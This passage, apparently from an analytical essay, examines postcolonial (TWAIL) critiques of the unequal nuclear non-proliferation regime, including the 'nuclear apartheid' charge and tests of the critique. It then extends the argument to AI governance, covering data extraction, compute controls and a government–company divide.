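Inspection is also unequal. Only non-nuclear parties must accept safeguards. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto any further demands on itself, which Iraq, North Korea and Iran could not do. In 1981 the Council called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under international safeguards. Israel did not comply, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

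However, the division between the two tiers does not match the old colonial one. China is in the upper tier, although Western powers imposed unequal treaties on it. Germany, Japan and Italy are in the lower tier and admit inspectors. The Loop's *The Global South's challenge to nuclear colonialism* makes a better case about the damage done by nuclear programmes, citing tests in Algeria, Australia and the Pacific, and uranium mining that exposed people in Niger to radiation.

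### "Nuclear apartheid"

In *Law as discursive resource*, Sidra Hamidi (2019) traces the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to the eighteen-nation committee that negotiated the NPT in Geneva. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, told the committee that countries with purely civilian programmes could tolerate apartheid in weapons, but not "an atomic apartheid" that held back their economies. He was therefore objecting mainly to limits on civilian technology. The phrase also linked disarmament with opposition to white rule in South Africa, two causes that the non-aligned countries shared.

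India later used the charge to defend its own bomb. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, its foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, published an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Pakistan makes the same complaint while seeking recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Hamidi concludes that these governments use the phrase to gain status within the hierarchy. Biswas, whom she cites, objects that it presents the bomb as a democratic right of states although nuclear weapons are undemocratic. The charge fairly describes the treaty's two classes of states, but it does not release any party from its promise.

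### The case for the regimes

Hamidi's research also offers a reply to the critics, because it shows that weaker states helped create the two nuclear categories. Ireland drew the distinction in UN resolutions from 1958. In Geneva, Sweden and Poland spoke of a "non-nuclear club", and Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers" to show that giving up the bomb did not make them inferior. The non-aligned delegations also pushed for the disarmament clause, though India did not get the timetable it wanted. Hamidi thinks these states also strengthened the hierarchy by embracing the non-nuclear label.

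Chimni's argument is harder to apply to the NPT than to the WTO. Eight non-aligned countries sat on the committee that negotiated the treaty and changed its text, and India and Pakistan never joined it. But most of the treaty's present parties had no seat on the committee, and many were still colonies at the time.

Weaker states also gain security from their neighbours' promises not to build a bomb. Latin American governments opened their own treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region in 1967, a year before the NPT. They judged the benefit for themselves, which distinguishes this argument from colonial powers' claims to benefit the people they ruled, though a critic could compare the two.

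Formal equality may be the most useful legal tool that weak states have. *Whose Sovereignty?* (2004) warns that anyone who drops the concept of sovereignty will misunderstand how international society still works. Anghie began his career working on an example, as a research assistant for an inquiry into phosphate mining that had devastated Nauru while Australia administered the island. Nauru, with about 10,000 people, then sued Australia at the International Court of Justice. The Court agreed in 1992 to hear the main claim, and Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars. Nauru could sue only because Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, which most nuclear-armed states have not done for disarmament claims.

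Weak states can also write their own treaties. Ritchie (2022) describes how Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Switzerland and others led a campaign about the human effects of nuclear weapons, which resulted in the 2017 treaty prohibiting them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the rule of consent that let these countries make the treaty also means that it does not bind the states they most wanted to include.

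Some of the movement's sympathisers criticise it on practical grounds. *Let Us All Agree to Die a Little* (2024) argues that the movement's many insights have not produced coherent legal positions that people in the Global South could use, partly because its scholars are ambivalent about the Third World state. A government facing an unequal treaty needs to know which clause to challenge and in which court, and a history of colonialism seldom provides that information.

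### What evidence would decide?

Negotiating records can help test Chimni's account, which gains support if weaker states' proposals survive only when great powers do not mind them. The evidence from the law of the sea is mixed. Chile and Peru claimed 200-mile maritime zones in 1947, and these zones are now accepted law, although the leading naval powers resisted them for decades. But the United States ended up with one of the largest zones, so it gave up less by eventually agreeing than its early opposition suggests.

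Comparing how similar breaches by different states were treated would be a more direct test. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. It reported Iran two years later. South Korea had enriched a fraction of a gram and then cooperated, while Iran had hidden a large programme for eighteen years, so the difference in treatment may reflect their conduct rather than favouritism. Researchers would need many pairs of cases matched for scale and concealment to separate the effect of power from the effect of conduct.

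Assessing the benefits of each regime would require comparing it with what would probably have happened without it. Chimni points out that the North–South gap widened as international institutions grew, but this alone does not show that the institutions caused the widening.

### The critique and AI

Jake Effoduh and Miracle Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, apply the movement's ideas to AI. They argue that companies take African data to improve their models and return little, much as colonial powers took raw materials. They describe Kenyan content moderators who review disturbing material for low pay, and investment treaties that make it harder for governments to regulate foreign firms. They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, and they want any UN treaty on AI to give the Global South fair representation in the bodies that set standards. They do not discuss chip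 controls or bans on frontier training.

Other writers focus on who makes the rules. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) find that Western countries and companies dominate the process and often sideline other countries' priorities. In July 2026, before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two civil society networks denounced the emerging AI order as illegitimate and called for "a South-led AI paradigm" (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

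*The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes closest to addressing a two-tier regime. It argues that controls based on computing power amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. It claims that compute thresholds keep out local developers and make them depend on services from richer countries, while regulators overlook surveillance tools that need no large language model. The paper makes a policy argument and does not identify a legal rule that the controls break.

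The strength of this argument also depends on how the controls are designed. Under Scher and colleagues' equal cap, small training runs would need no approval. The Nairobi students whom Effoduh and Mudeyi describe, who train a model on a borrowed laptop, would not come close to exceeding it. A refusal to sell chips, however, could affect projects well below the cap.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) suggests that the most important divide may be between governments and companies rather than between North and South. If so, a treaty that licensed the United States to develop frontier AI would mostly benefit a few American firms, which Washington too might struggle to control.
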